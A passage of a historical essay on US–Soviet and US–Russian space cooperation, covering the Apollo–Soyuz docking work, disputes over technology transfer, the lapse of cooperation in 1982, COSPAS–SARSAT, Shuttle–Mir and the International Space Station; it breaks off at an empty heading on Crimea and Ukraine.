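A more serious problem appeared in the American mechanism in October 1974, when a misaligned test at Rockwell's California factory left a gap of about six millimetres between the two halves. Analysis suggested that an alignment pin could bind in its socket under a sideways force of about 300 pounds, while forces in flight might reach 250 to 450 pounds. If a pin stuck, the motor could overload and break a cable, which would make the mechanism useless for the rest of the flight. Robert White, who led the American docking team in Moscow, thought the analysis was too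 pessimistic and argued against changing finished hardware so late. Lunney overruled him and told Bushuyev about the fault in detail.

The Soviets agreed to the change on condition that they could keep their own pins and sockets, because replacing them would have meant taking much of the mechanism apart. The Americans fitted new parts to their two units in Moscow, which took a few hours each. In January 1975 the teams tested the altered American mechanism against a Soviet one and found no binding. Because both sides had kept to a common interface, one side could correct a design fault without making the other rebuild anything.

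### What crossed, and what did not

Much of the exchange consisted of interface drawings and joint test results. But the two craft could affect each other in ways other than through the docking rings, so safety concerns repeatedly led the engineers to ask about the rest of each other's spacecraft.

For example, American engineers feared that Apollo's powerful radio antenna might set off the small explosive charges that Soyuz carried for jobs such as emergency separation. They added switches to limit where the antenna could point. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975) mentions Soviet tests suggesting that the signal was too weak to do harm and the limits might be unnecessary. To settle the matter, the Soviets had to test their charges and tell the Americans the results. Cloth and equipment that were safe in Soyuz might also burn readily in Apollo's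 pure oxygen, so the Soviets had to certify whatever they took across, including cameras and the cosmonauts' flight clothing.

The Americans learned more from discussions about air leaks. The Soviets kept urging NASA to make its side more airtight, since an Apollo could lose a tenth of a pound of air an hour, about ten times the rate of a Soyuz. According to Ezell and Ezell, the reason was that Soyuz carried no stored gas to replace what leaked out, which the Americans learned only much later. This helped them understand the deaths of the three Soyuz 11 cosmonauts, whose cabin lost pressure on the way home in 1971. Work on joining the two spacecraft had revealed a weakness in the Soviet one, the kind of exposure that Sergei Khrushchev said his father had feared.

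The Americans also received reports on Soviet flights. Bushuyev told Lunney about the Soyuz 15 failure, and later gave full details of Soyuz 16, which flew in December 1974 to rehearse the Soviet half of the joint mission. NASA's safety reports covered the control problems on Gemini 8 and Apollo 13, two flights that had nearly ended in disaster, in a level of detail that surprised Bushuyev.

The two sides also exchanged hardware. NASA supplied radio transceivers of the type used in the Apollo lunar module and units that let Apollo measure its distance from Soyuz, and the Soviets installed them in their spacecraft. NASA built its own equipment for talking to Soyuz on the Soviet frequency. In early 1974, the Soviets sent radio equipment to Houston, where engineers from both sides spent two months testing whether it worked with the American equipment. The Soviets also provided a docking seal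 for tests at Rockwell.

Each side saw a good deal of the other's facilities. NASA scheduled training for Soviet specialists at the Grumman factory in New York state, where they would learn to test the American radios. Other Soviet visitors watched seal tests at Rockwell. Meeting records compiled by Ezell and Ezell also show flight controllers attending lectures in each other's control centres and cosmonauts practising in the Apollo simulator. In February 1975 both crews toured the launch pads at Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

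The two countries exchanged almost nothing about launch vehicles. Each used a rocket it already had, and none of the five working groups had the job of comparing engines or guidance systems. This was probably the most important omission, because rockets were the part of spaceflight closest to missiles. The countries also did not design a spacecraft together or set up joint production, so neither had to teach the other how to manufacture its designs.

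The Soviets also held back information the Americans asked for. In June 1973, Soviet engineers were unprepared and reluctant to supply the agreed data on how Soyuz controlled its position, though they provided it at a special meeting in Houston the next month. On the first day of the July 1972 talks, Soviet planners did not mention that they intended to have a second Soyuz ready in case the first failed. An American planner found out late that night, when an interpreter read him a Soviet document. He had spent the day arguing about which country should launch first, and the plan for a second Soyuz invalidated his argument. Before Soyuz 16, the Soviets offered NASA five days' notice of the launch if it kept the information from the press, but NASA preferred to have no notice.

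Greater openness hurt Soviet prestige. In 1974 *Aviation Week*, drawing on conversations with NASA astronauts, reported that parts of Soyuz were less capable than the Mercury craft that Americans had flown more than a decade earlier. Ezell and Ezell argue that the comparison was unfair in one respect. Soviet engineers had designed Soyuz to fly in Earth orbit under ground control, with the cosmonauts as monitors, so it did not need the navigation equipment that took Apollo to the Moon. The Soviets still took offence, and Lunney warned his staff not to share their opinions of Soviet hardware with the press.

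### The flight and its cost

Soyuz 19 took off first, carrying Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov. Apollo followed about seven and a half hours later with Thomas Stafford, Donald Slayton and Vance Brand. The craft docked at an altitude of 225 kilometres, and for two days the crews visited each other, carried out five joint experiments and appeared on live television. The two craft then undocked and docked again, with Soyuz in the active role. Swan reports that both mechanisms worked perfectly.

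The project cost NASA $214.2 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment in *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*. That figure excludes an Apollo spacecraft and a Saturn IB rocket, together worth another $100 million, which the project got free because they were left over from the Moon programme. Including them brings the total to about $314 million, and NASA may also have had substantial support costs that it did not charge to the project. The Soviet government never published its budget, so nobody can say whether the two countries paid similar amounts.

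Critics called the flight a costly space circus. The criticism was fair for the docking system, since this was the last Apollo to fly and no other spacecraft was ready to use the American mechanism. As an investment in space rescue, the project made sense only if later spacecraft used a similar system.

### Did the planners mean to limit technology transfer?

Apollo–Soyuz used separate mechanisms, separate rockets and a narrow interface between the two spacecraft. This arrangement may have been chosen to protect American technology, but it could have limited technology transfer even if nobody chose it for that reason. Concern about such transfer predated the project. In 1964 Webb had warned President Johnson, in a report that the Defense Department and the CIA had reviewed, that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology.

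The best evidence of intent would be a paper from the years of negotiation that set out what American engineers had to withhold from their Soviet partners. Eliot's *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, which a NASA official drafted for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, shortly before Low's trip to Moscow in April 1972, set out what Low should obtain there. He was to make sure that the Soviets accepted the principles of organization, management, scheduling and operation that a joint flight required. The memorandum does not mention technology transfer, although a secret paper to Kissinger would have been a natural place to raise it. It is short and concerns one meeting, so the omission proves little, but its stated aim fits poorly with the claim. NASA wanted the Soviets to adopt particular ways of running a project, and skill in managing a space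 programme was part of the know-how that Kraft considered so hard to acquire.

Other official papers point to diplomacy. Nixon's decision of July 1970 went to the secretary of defense as well as to NASA and the State Department, so the Pentagon knew early and had a chance to object. The Eliot memorandum is largely about giving the president something to announce at the May summit. In September 1974 President Gerald Ford met the cosmonauts and called the project "an important step forward in U.S.-Soviet relations", according to the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021). None of this rules out Pentagon or CIA limits on what the engineers could share. But unless a paper setting such limits turns up, the claim that planners designed the project around them is an inference from the form the project took.

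Engineering convenience explains much of that arrangement, and the engineers recorded their reasons at the time. They used existing spacecraft because they already had them, and kept different shock absorbers because each team trusted the type it had flown. When Johnson came back from Moscow in December 1971, he wrote that each side needed a vast amount of the other's technical detail, including drawings and performance analyses, and that progress on this had been too limited. He considered giving each country responsibility for particular parts of the interface but thought that dividing up the work would take as long as doing it. He instead recommended very frequent meetings at which the main designers could make decisions on the spot, which suggests that he was not trying to minimize contact.

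NASA also habitually divided projects this way. Under Frutkin's rules, which predated Apollo–Soyuz and applied to friendly countries too, each partner paid for its own contribution to a specific project. Frutkin accompanied Low to the talks with Keldysh in 1971. These rules would have produced a fairly clean division of work even if nobody in Washington had worried about Soviet missiles.

Soviet secrecy explains many of the gaps in what the Americans knew about Soyuz, though not the two docking mechanisms, which the engineers had other reasons to build separately. If American officials had been the main barrier, the record should contain requests from Soviet engineers for information that NASA refused to give. Instead, most of the recorded complaints are that the Americans pressed for data on controls and life support and the Soviets delivered it late. This may partly be because the available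 record is mostly American. But NASA's decisions to supply radios, open factories and describe its own near-disasters are hard to reconcile with a policy of giving away as little as possible.

Engineering convenience was probably the main reason the two countries kept their hardware separate, while Soviet secrecy was the main limit on the flow of information. Concern about technology transfer may have played a less visible part. Officials who wanted to protect missile technology had little reason to intervene in a plan that already excluded rockets, and Kraft noted that journals and libraries already held descriptions of many NASA systems. If so, technology was protected largely because both countries already had a working spacecraft, since a partner without one would have needed help with far more than docking.

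## What Apollo–Soyuz gave away, and why cooperation lapsed, 1975–1985

The Apollo–Soyuz engineers exchanged little hardware, so the argument after the flight was mostly about know-how. Critics said the Soviet Union had learned how NASA ran a complicated project and had been allowed to pose as a technical equal. Defenders replied that nobody had found any harm. Meanwhile, the two governments renewed their space agreement in 1977 and planned a second joint flight. The United States shelved the flight in 1978 and let the agreement expire in 1982.

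### The argument over know-how

Ten years after the docking, the Office of Technology Assessment presented both sides of the dispute in *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (July 1985). Some observers believed the Soviets had gained valuable information about command and control, the methods ground controllers use to direct a spacecraft and its crew. They mentioned the experimental data-relay systems NASA used to keep the astronauts safe. They also thought Soviet officials had seen how NASA managed very complex systems.

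The critics were right that Apollo–Soyuz exposed the Soviets to American methods. Soviet flight controllers had attended lectures in Houston's control centre, and NASA had wanted the Soviets to accept its principles of management and scheduling. Such skills could also be useful to an organization that builds missiles. But the critics inferred what Soviet visitors had learned from what they had seen, and the study's account of the critics' case includes no Soviet weapon or spacecraft that improved as a result.

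Defenders of Apollo–Soyuz relied on a 1980 Congressional Research Service report that found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects from any technological giveaway" to either side. They could also cite Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's director of research, who called the flight a "major cooperative achievement", according to Whelan's *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space* (1982), a chapter written for a Senate committee. The Pentagon had more reason than most to complain about a leak, although Currie also served in the administration that had flown the mission.

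As late as 1985, however, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no study devoted to the security risks of space cooperation with the Soviet Union.

A lack of evidence of harm is more reassuring when investigators were more likely to find any harm that occurred. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that the flight helped the Soviet military. If an inquiry had a 90% chance of detecting real help and found none, the probability of help falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the inquiry had only a 20% chance of detecting it, the probability falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

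These figures are invented, but Apollo–Soyuz was probably much closer to the one-in-five case for know-how. An expert could recognize a copied American radio if it turned up in a Soviet spacecraft, but outsiders couldn't see into the Soviet organizations that might have adopted a better way of scheduling tests. Those organizations could also have learned it from publications or spies, so even a visible improvement would have been hard to trace to the flight. The 1980 finding is therefore some evidence that hardware did not leak, but very little evidence that management skill did not.

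The complaint about equal standing had better evidence. During the flight, Soviet newspapers reported that American specialists had praised "the high technical qualities of the Soyuz", and they consistently implied that the Soviet Union led in spaceflight because of its Marxist ideology. It is less clear that this harmed the United States, where press reports described Soyuz as primitive.

A 1982 State Department report to the Senate listed space among four scientific agreements that it said benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union. Supporters of cooperation argued that the Soviets could read about much of NASA's work in journals anyway. By contrast, official exchanges supplied about 90% of the scientific and technical information the United States received from the Soviets, according to one estimate.

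By this argument, a count of relative gains should include in the rival's gain, W in Grieco's formula, only what the rival could not have got without the deal. An open society then gives away less by cooperating than it appears to, and a closed one gives away more. The argument works well for published science but less well for the experience of running a joint mission, which the Soviets could not have got from a journal and which was the critics' concern.

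### What counts as sensitive, and who decides

The Office of Technology Assessment expected officials in any larger joint project to have trouble defining what was militarily sensitive, deciding who should judge that, and protecting sensitive equipment while a partner used it.

It was hard to define which technologies were sensitive because so much space technology is dual-use. A 1979 export law required the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies, but many people found the list too long and vague to use. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences called for cutting it drastically so that officials could concentrate on the items that mattered. The law expired in 1983, and President Ronald Reagan kept its controls in force by executive order while Congress argued for more than two years over a replacement. In December 1984 NASA gave its administrator the power to withhold some unclassified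 technical information.

These broad controls also affected allies. Spencer Batiste, a British member of Parliament, said in 1985 that the European Space Agency considered the Pentagon's fear of leaks to the Soviet bloc one of the biggest problems in planning a space station with the Americans. American policymakers were still arguing over what to control when satellite exports became an issue in the 1990s.

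Several agencies shared the decision on whether a joint project was safe. A proposal went first to its sponsoring agency and then to meetings between agencies, many of them informal, where the outcome depended a good deal on who attended. Even Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who defended export controls in principle, called their administration "scandalously inept". American scientists who contributed to VEGA, a pair of Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet, described a "maze" of people and conflicting agencies. Their proposals carried little risk, and all eventually passed.

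Scientists and agencies knew how nervous officials were, so they censored themselves before the formal review began. Several Americans who had taken part in joint work thought larger proposals might have met "insurmountable" resistance. The official record of refusals leaves out proposals that nobody submitted, so a low number could mean either that few proposals were risky or that people had stopped making risky ones.

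### The French and their sealed boxes

France had the longest and most extensive space cooperation with the Soviet Union of any Western country, so French officials had more practice at protecting equipment in Soviet hands. They also knew the risk. In 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet technological spies, and it warned scientists entering joint projects that the separation of the Soviet civilian and military space programmes was a "myth".

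French officials checked each proposed project against a list of sensitive technologies, and a committee from several ministries gave the final approval. The committee could limit Soviet access to people, techniques or equipment. Some sensitive devices travelled in protective packaging meant to make each one a "black box", a sealed unit that a partner can install and use without seeing how it works.

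American officials had less faith in such boxes than the French did. Critics of the French system said the packaging did not always work and that the French list left out dual-use technology. A sealed box protects a device well from a technician who handles it for an afternoon, but much less well from a partner who has it for months and is willing to break the seal. No casing can hide an instrument's performance from people who receive its data.

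French planners admitted that the Soviets probably picked up some know-how, such as in data processing, but said none of it was militarily significant, partly because the Soviets were already advanced in some of the fields concerned. France counted a technology as sensitive only if it had a direct military application. American rules also covered technologies with indirect military uses, and American officials thought it legitimate to consider whether a sale would strengthen the Soviet economy. France could therefore see no harm in a transfer that the United States found unacceptable, and better packaging would not have settled that disagreement.

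France also had more to gain. *Le Figaro* reported in 1983 that Sigma, a French telescope due to fly on a Soviet satellite, would cost France about 80 million francs with Soviet help, compared with at least 400 million alone. Savings that large give a government a strong motive to judge the risks small. The United States had its own rockets, so it could be stricter.

### The second joint flight, 1977–1978

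Frutkin and his NASA colleagues raised the idea of another project with the Soviets in May 1975, two months before Apollo and Soyuz docked. The Soviets wanted to finish the first project before committing to a second, but by October 1976 the two sides had agreed to study one.

In May 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study a flight in which the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spacecraft then under development, would meet a Salyut space station. A week later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko renewed the 1972 intergovernmental agreement for five years, effective 24 May.

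The plan made technical sense. Salyut could stay in orbit for a long time, and the Shuttle could make repeated trips to it with heavy supplies. Noel Hinners, who ran NASA's space science, told a House committee in February 1978 that the United States had nothing planned that could match Salyut's endurance. But he would support the flight only if its experiments could compete with NASA's other plans and the two countries split the resources roughly equally. According to Whelan, the two working groups had met in Moscow in November 1977, and the Soviets had presented 11 proposals. The groups assumed a first flight in 1981 and planned to meet again in April 1978.

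The United States asked to postpone that meeting while its agencies reviewed the project, and it never resumed the talks. In February 1980 NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, told the Senate that the groups had been inactive for "something over a year and a half", so they had stopped work by the summer of 1978.

Whelan blames international politics, citing the Carter administration's criticism of Soviet human rights abuses, the American recognition of China in January 1979, reports of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But most of these events came after the talks had stopped, and only the human rights quarrel came early enough to have started the review.

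*History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* adds that by 1978 the White House doubted that the United States should be seen as a partner in another spectacular and costly manned mission. If so, prestige and money mattered as well as human rights. The Soviet cosmonaut Alexei Leonov also blamed delays to the Shuttle, whose first flight slipped from 1979 to 1981.

Neither American history gives technology transfer as the reason for the halt. The agencies may still have discussed it, since the Soviets would have been working with a new American spacecraft rather than one about to be retired. Until their review becomes available, the best explanation is political and financial, with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ending hopes of reviving a project that had already stalled.

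### Afghanistan, Poland and the lapse of 1982

President Jimmy Carter's administration cut space cooperation sharply, along with other ties, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, which included letting the space agreement expire when it came up for renewal in May 1982. The joint working groups no longer existed, and the State Department's policy was to complete existing projects but start no new ones. The "cold line" for weather data closed in 1984.

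Washington now made cooperation in space depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, just as Khrushchev had made it depend on disarmament in 1961.

Linkage was clearly the immediate cause of the lapse. The administration acted to show its abhorrence of martial law, and the timing fits that motive. It also let American equipment keep flying on Soviet spacecraft, which would have been odd if its main worry had been technology leaks.

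Fears about technology transfer also grew during this period. In April 1982, a month before the agreement expired, Reagan signed an order that widened the range of information the government could classify. Such fears probably made officials less willing to defend the agreement, and they would have made a large replacement project very hard to approve. Self-censorship makes their full effect impossible to measure. But the evidence suggests that linkage decided whether there would be an agreement, while technology fears limited how ambitious joint work could be.

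France reacted differently to the same Soviet government. It cut back some joint work, for instance in nuclear physics, over the invasion of Afghanistan and the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it kept its space projects. In 1982 Jean-Loup Chrétien flew on a Soviet spacecraft despite protests from many French scientists. French planners reasoned that withdrawing from a project could influence Moscow only if Moscow badly wanted it, which was seldom true of space projects. Stopping would have hurt the French programme far more than it affected Soviet policy.

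A National Academy of Sciences study, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives their reasoning some support. It found little conclusive evidence that signing or ending scientific agreements had changed another country's policy. Many American supporters of linkage would not have disputed this, since they wanted to protest rather than to coerce. Cancelling a joint project was a stronger protest than a speech and safer than military action, and its drawbacks were hard to see and came later.

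Opponents of the protest answered that it could do real harm. The historian Loren Graham wrote in 1978 that dissident Soviet scientists felt safer when they had ties to Western colleagues, so cutting those ties could hurt the people the protest was meant to help. Some at NASA and elsewhere added that cooperation is easier to end than to restart.

### What survived

Some joint work continued through the worst of these years. Between 1975 and 1979, three Soviet satellites carried 11, seven and 14 American biology experiments, respectively. In 1983, a year after the agreement lapsed, a fourth satellite, Cosmos 1514, carried monkeys and American medical devices. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that same year. The United States protested by ending talks on a transport agreement but let the satellite project go ahead.

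The two sides had planned the Cosmos 1514 biology flight before the lapse, so Washington could let it finish without appearing to reward Moscow. The Soviets supplied the satellite and the rocket for the biology flights, so American engineers did not have to reveal anything about their own spacecraft or rockets. Space scientists at a 1984 workshop held by the Office of Technology Assessment rated the life sciences exchanges as valuable. They thought joint science worked best when it had a specific goal, combined different strengths and used instruments that raised few worries about technology transfer.

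VEGA was more awkward, because it was a new Soviet mission and the two governments had no agreement covering it. Three American-built instruments flew on the probes all the same:

- a dust counter by John Simpson of the University of Chicago
- an instrument by Boris Ragent of NASA's Ames Research Center for studying the clouds of Venus
- a mass spectrometer, which identifies gases by the mass of their particles, by John Hsieh of the University of Arizona

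Simpson's counter travelled inside a German package from the Max Planck Institute, and the other two went through Hungarian partners.

Sending the instruments through other countries did little to protect the technology, since they had to pass the American review first and ended up on Soviet spacecraft either way. It mainly spared the two governments embarrassment and let them avoid sharing prestige, while the scientists still got their data. Washington did not have to sign anything with Moscow, and the Soviet press ignored or denied the American contribution.

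The same approach worked for the wider effort to study Halley's Comet. NASA, the European Space Agency, Japan and the Soviet Union coordinated their work through an informal group founded in 1981. Under one plan, NASA's antennas would track the Soviet VEGA probes, which would reach the comet first and help the Europeans aim their own craft, Giotto.

### COSPAS–SARSAT

The most successful survivor was a rescue system. COSPAS was its Soviet half, and SARSAT was the half built by the United States, Canada and France. The four countries signed their agreement in 1979, and it took effect in 1980. The system works as follows:

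1. A ship or aircraft in distress sends out a radio signal from an emergency beacon.
2. A satellite passing overhead picks up the signal and relays it to a ground station.
3. The frequency that the satellite receives is higher while it approaches the beacon and lower as it moves away. This change, called the Doppler shift, lets the station work out where the beacon is.
4. A national control centre passes the location to the nearest rescue service.

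The system's first satellite, which was Soviet, went into orbit in June 1982, weeks after the space agreement expired. An American one followed in March 1983 but failed in June 1984, and its replacement did not fly until that December. For much of the system's early life, Americans in distress depended entirely on Soviet satellites. In October 1984 the participating countries agreed to keep the service going through 1990. By April 1985 the system had helped save about 374 people.

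None of them were Soviet or from the Eastern bloc, because Soviet ships and aircraft did not routinely carry the beacons. The United States had beacons on more than 200,000 civilian aircraft and 6,000 ships, and half of the 312 people rescued by October 1984 were in American incidents. A strict concern for relative gains would have given Moscow a reason to quit. Powell's version of the theory better explains why Moscow stayed, since the United States could not turn the rescues into a military advantage. The Soviet merchant marine ministry, which ran COSPAS, also wanted a compatible system for its own fleet.

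The design made the project safe as well as useful. Each side built its own satellites and ground stations, and they agreed on matters such as radio frequencies. They exchanged no technology and had little contact beyond messages between control centres and occasional planning meetings. Either half could work without the other, so neither government could shut down the whole service by leaving. The project's humanitarian purpose and other countries' involvement made it easier to defend when relations were bad. A government that pulled out to punish its rival would have put lives at risk, including those of its own citizens.

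### Congress asks for a renewal

By 1984 many in Washington wanted broader cooperation again. Senator Spark Matsunaga introduced a joint resolution, which Reagan signed on 30 October as Public Law 98-562. It said the president should try to renew the expired agreement, keep seeking Soviet consent to a simulated space rescue, and explore further joint ventures. Reagan's administration had already proposed the rescue, in which a Shuttle would approach a Salyut station and an astronaut with a jetpack would fly across. This would have needed even less shared hardware than Apollo–Soyuz, because the two craft would not have docked.

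The law stated what Congress wanted but did not settle how to protect technology or when politics should interrupt a project. Its original title presented joint work as an alternative to an arms race in space. Reagan, who was pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme, welcomed cooperation but called parts of the preamble "very speculative".

Soviet officials then set their own political conditions for cooperation. They said the missile defence programme would be a serious obstacle to any major joint work and that the two governments had to resolve the larger military questions first. Several prominent Soviet scientists wanted to expand cooperation but stressed that this was hard without an agreement between the governments. By the summer of 1985, Moscow had not officially responded to any of the American proposals.

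## Cooperation with Russia since 1987: Shuttle–Mir and the International Space Station

In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader the year before, exchanged letters with Reagan and stopped making joint work conditional on progress in space arms control. Delegations met in Moscow that September and agreed on 16 areas for cooperation, and in April 1987 the two foreign ministers signed a new space agreement covering space medicine, astronomy, the planets and the Earth sciences. The Soviet Union later dissolved, and Russia became poor. By 1994 NASA had contracted to pay the Russian space agency $400 million and was designing a space station that would rely on Russian engines to stay in orbit.

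### From a list of 16 projects to joint crews

The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) attributes much of the 1987 agreement's restrictive form to the experience of the 1970s, which included a long review of Apollo–Soyuz by several American agencies. The reviewers found that the flight had leaked no technology, but they accepted that the Soviets had probably learned a good deal about how NASA manages large projects, which gives official support to part of the critics' case. They also recommended keeping any later projects at arm's length and examining each proposal separately.

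The negotiators therefore attached a list of the 16 approved areas to the agreement. In May 1988 the two governments added the right to fly instruments on each other's robotic spacecraft. American agencies still refused to approve more prominent robotic work on Mars or joint human spaceflight other than medical research.

The two countries agreed in principle to fly an American ozone-mapping instrument on a Soviet Meteor-3 weather satellite, but even for this project they took more than two years to settle the terms, largely because American agencies were negotiating with one another over technology transfer. The satellite went up in August 1991. American engineers were still in Moscow checking the instrument when opponents of Gorbachev attempted a coup, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

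President George Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin concluded a new space cooperation agreement at their first summit, in June 1992. Its drafters intended it more to permit projects than to restrict them, and it provided for flights involving the Space Shuttle and Mir, the space station the Soviet Union had begun building in orbit in 1986. No agreement since 1977 had offered any prospect of joint human spaceflight. Russia has since extended the 1992 agreement to 2030, according to *Russia Extends Space Cooperation With U.S. Until 2030* (Johnson's Russia List).

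The cosmonaut Sergei Krikalev flew on the Shuttle in February 1994, and the astronaut Norman Thagard went to Mir on a Soyuz in March 1995. Under the Shuttle–Mir programme, the two agencies planned seven to ten Shuttle flights to the station and five long stays by Americans. NASA had not had its own station since Skylab in the mid-1970s, so it had much to learn from the Russians about keeping people in orbit for months.

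Russian customs held up American equipment until Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin intervened. A Russian laboratory module was also late, so planners expected Thagard to have about two weeks with its equipment instead of two months.

### The bargain of 1993

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered NASA to redesign Freedom, the station it was planning with Europe, Japan and Canada, because it had become too expensive. NASA quietly brought in a few senior Russian engineers as advisers. They had little influence that spring, but a larger Russian team took an active part over the summer. On 2 September Gore and Chernomyrdin announced that they expected Russia to join the project.

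The announcement was part of a wider bargain. The United States agreed to bring Russia into the station, pay it $400 million over four years, and let it sell up to eight commercial launches between 1993 and 2000. In exchange, Russia agreed to stop transferring cryogenic rocket engine technology to India.

A cryogenic engine, which is good for lifting heavy satellites into high orbits, burns propellants that are liquid only when extremely cold, usually hydrogen and oxygen. American officials objected to the Indian deal under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement in which supplier countries limit exports that could help others build missiles for weapons of mass destruction. Whether the engine was dangerous was debatable, since the propellants boil away and a missile that uses them can't be kept ready to launch for long. But India would also have gained know-how in high-performance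 pumps and materials, and Washington wanted Russia to get used to following the regime's rules.

Clinton used linkage as an inducement, offering Russia cooperation and money as a reward for changing its conduct. Khrushchev and Reagan had instead withheld cooperation.

The $400 million was part of what NASA expected to spend in Russia. The Office of Technology Assessment put the total at nearly $650 million over four years, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organizations in that period.

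| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contract with the Russian Space Agency, mainly for Shuttle–Mir | $400 million |
| First docking mechanism and a control module for the station | at least $210 million |
| Two flights of biology satellites | $16 million |
| Smaller purchases | at least $10 million |

These payments broke NASA's old rule that each partner pays for its own contribution. NASA's managers thought Russia couldn't afford to take part otherwise. They protected themselves by paying only when the Russians delivered, and by March 1995 they had released $62.5 million of the first year's $100 million.

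Even this sum was large for the Russian Space Agency. In 1994 the agency received about 450 billion roubles from the Russian treasury, roughly half of what it was due, and nearly 200 billion from the NASA contract. Russia's space workforce had shrunk by about a third in three years. Energia, which builds Soyuz, had once hired 2,000 young people a year and now hired 200.

NASA got at least seven dockings with Mir and up to 21 months aboard for its astronauts. Its planners also calculated that with Russian help they could finish the newly designed space station 15 months earlier, with a quarter more usable space and a crew of six instead of four.

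The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States benefited from cooperation with Russia at least as much in foreign policy as in space. American officials hoped the contracts would help stabilize the Russian economy and keep rocket engineers at home, since unpaid engineers might otherwise take jobs in countries that wanted missiles.

Some Americans asked why NASA should support the industry that had built much of the Soviet threat. Supporters replied that most or all of the money would go to the parts of the industry that worked on spaceflight. This answered the objection only partly, because a company that NASA paid for a docking mechanism could spend its other income on missiles, and the engineers NASA wanted to keep employed were valuable partly because they could build either. The better argument was that Russia already had more than enough missiles to destroy the United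 States, so a little more money for its rocket industry would change the military balance much less than a new missile programme in another country.

### How the station ties the partners together

In 1990 an official committee on the future of the American space programme had advised against putting any foreign contribution on the critical path of an American project, meaning the chain of steps in which one delay holds up everything after it. NASA had been reluctant to let even Canada occupy such a position. Three years later it gave one to Russia. Under the plans of 1993–94, Russia would provide:

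- the module that would steer and control the station during the early stages of assembly
- cargo ships whose engines would push the station back up, since the thin air at that height slowly drags it down
- all deliveries of fuel
- Soyuz spacecraft to serve as lifeboats from 1997 to 2002

The United States could not afford to develop backup versions of the control module and the lifeboat. The main fear in 1995 was that Russian factories would deliver late, and they did. Russia launched its service module, which holds living quarters and engines, in July 2000, about two years behind schedule.

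The Russian half of the station depends on American solar arrays for much of its electricity. The 1994 design included a separate Russian power platform, but Russia never launched it. At least one American and one Russian must also be aboard at all times to operate the two halves, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), NASA described the station as interdependent by design, with neither partner able to run it without the other.

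The station's builders had to tell each other more about their hardware than the Apollo–Soyuz engineers, who had shared fairly little about what lay behind the docking rings. In joint science projects, NASA still kept to clean interfaces and avoided technology transfer. On the station, however, Russian engineers helped with the redesign, and the American company Lockheed bought the control module from Khrunichev, the Russian firm that built it. The two space agencies also agreed on joint management. The Office of Technology Assessment advised both countries to seek, and to allow, a high degree of "interpenetration" between their programmes.

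NASA needed this openness because the station would depend on Russian modules for decades. Apollo had needed Soyuz for two days, and if Soyuz had failed, NASA would have lost one flight. For the station, NASA had to know whether a Russian supplier could pay its staff and whether the launch site at Baikonur, in newly independent Kazakhstan, was falling apart.

Some separation remained. Each country built its own rockets and crewed spacecraft, and the two agencies agreed on a specification for the Russian half of the station. American export controls continued to add time and cost. By the mid-1990s, Russian officials also feared technology transfer, because American companies were interested in Russian rocket engines and materials, fields in which Russia was strong.

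### The docking system returns

The Americans dropped the Apollo–Soyuz docking system after 1975, but Soviet engineers kept developing it. According to Hackaday (2025), its first successor, APAS-89, was for Buran, a Soviet shuttle that was supposed to dock with Mir but never got beyond testing. Engineers then adapted the design for the American Shuttle as APAS-95. Rockwell delivered the Shuttle's version in November 1994 with key parts from Energia.

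NASA was therefore buying from Russia an improved version of a design whose ring and guides its own engineers had contributed. The Shuttle used APAS-95 to dock with Mir until June 1998 and then with the International Space Station, where related mechanisms still join the main American and Russian modules. The androgynous design worked as well for a shuttle and a station as it had for two capsules, so engineers could adapt it without changing the basic idea.

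### The Iran Nonproliferation Act

American worries about Russian exports continued after the 1993 bargain, and in 2000 the United States again restricted space cooperation as a penalty. The Iran Nonproliferation Act, which Congress passed that year, banned payments to Russia in connection with the station unless the president determined that Russia was taking steps to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran.

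The ban became a problem in 2004, when President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would retire in 2010. NASA's astronauts would then be able to reach the station only on Soyuz, and NASA could not legally buy the seats. In November 2005 Bush signed an amendment that allowed the purchases through 2011. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said the amendment would help ensure "the continuous presence of U.S. astronauts" on the station, according to The Washington Times (2005).

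The Senate's text of the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* opens with a finding from the Director of Central Intelligence that Russian entities were still supplying missile-related goods abroad. Congress lifted the penalty while recording that the conduct it was meant to punish had continued. In 2008 NASA asked for an exemption for the life of the station, and Congress later amended the exemption again.

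This is fairly strong evidence that a state can't easily use a joint project as a threat once it depends on the project. In 2000 a ban on payments meant that NASA went without some extra Russian hardware, but by 2005 a ban would have meant losing its place aboard the station. The evidence on the earlier inducement is mixed. Russia had agreed to end a transfer to India under a single contract, which outsiders could monitor. Stopping many Russian firms and institutes from helping Iran was a much larger task, and the Russian government may not have been able to do it even if it had wanted to.

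The Shuttle flew its last mission in 2011, and NASA paid for Soyuz seats until SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. After a Soyuz docked at the station sprang a leak in December 2022, a NASA official told SpaceNews that cooperation still required extending the legal waiver, because NASA had to be able to provide funding to Russia.

### Crimea, Ukraine and the exchange of seats

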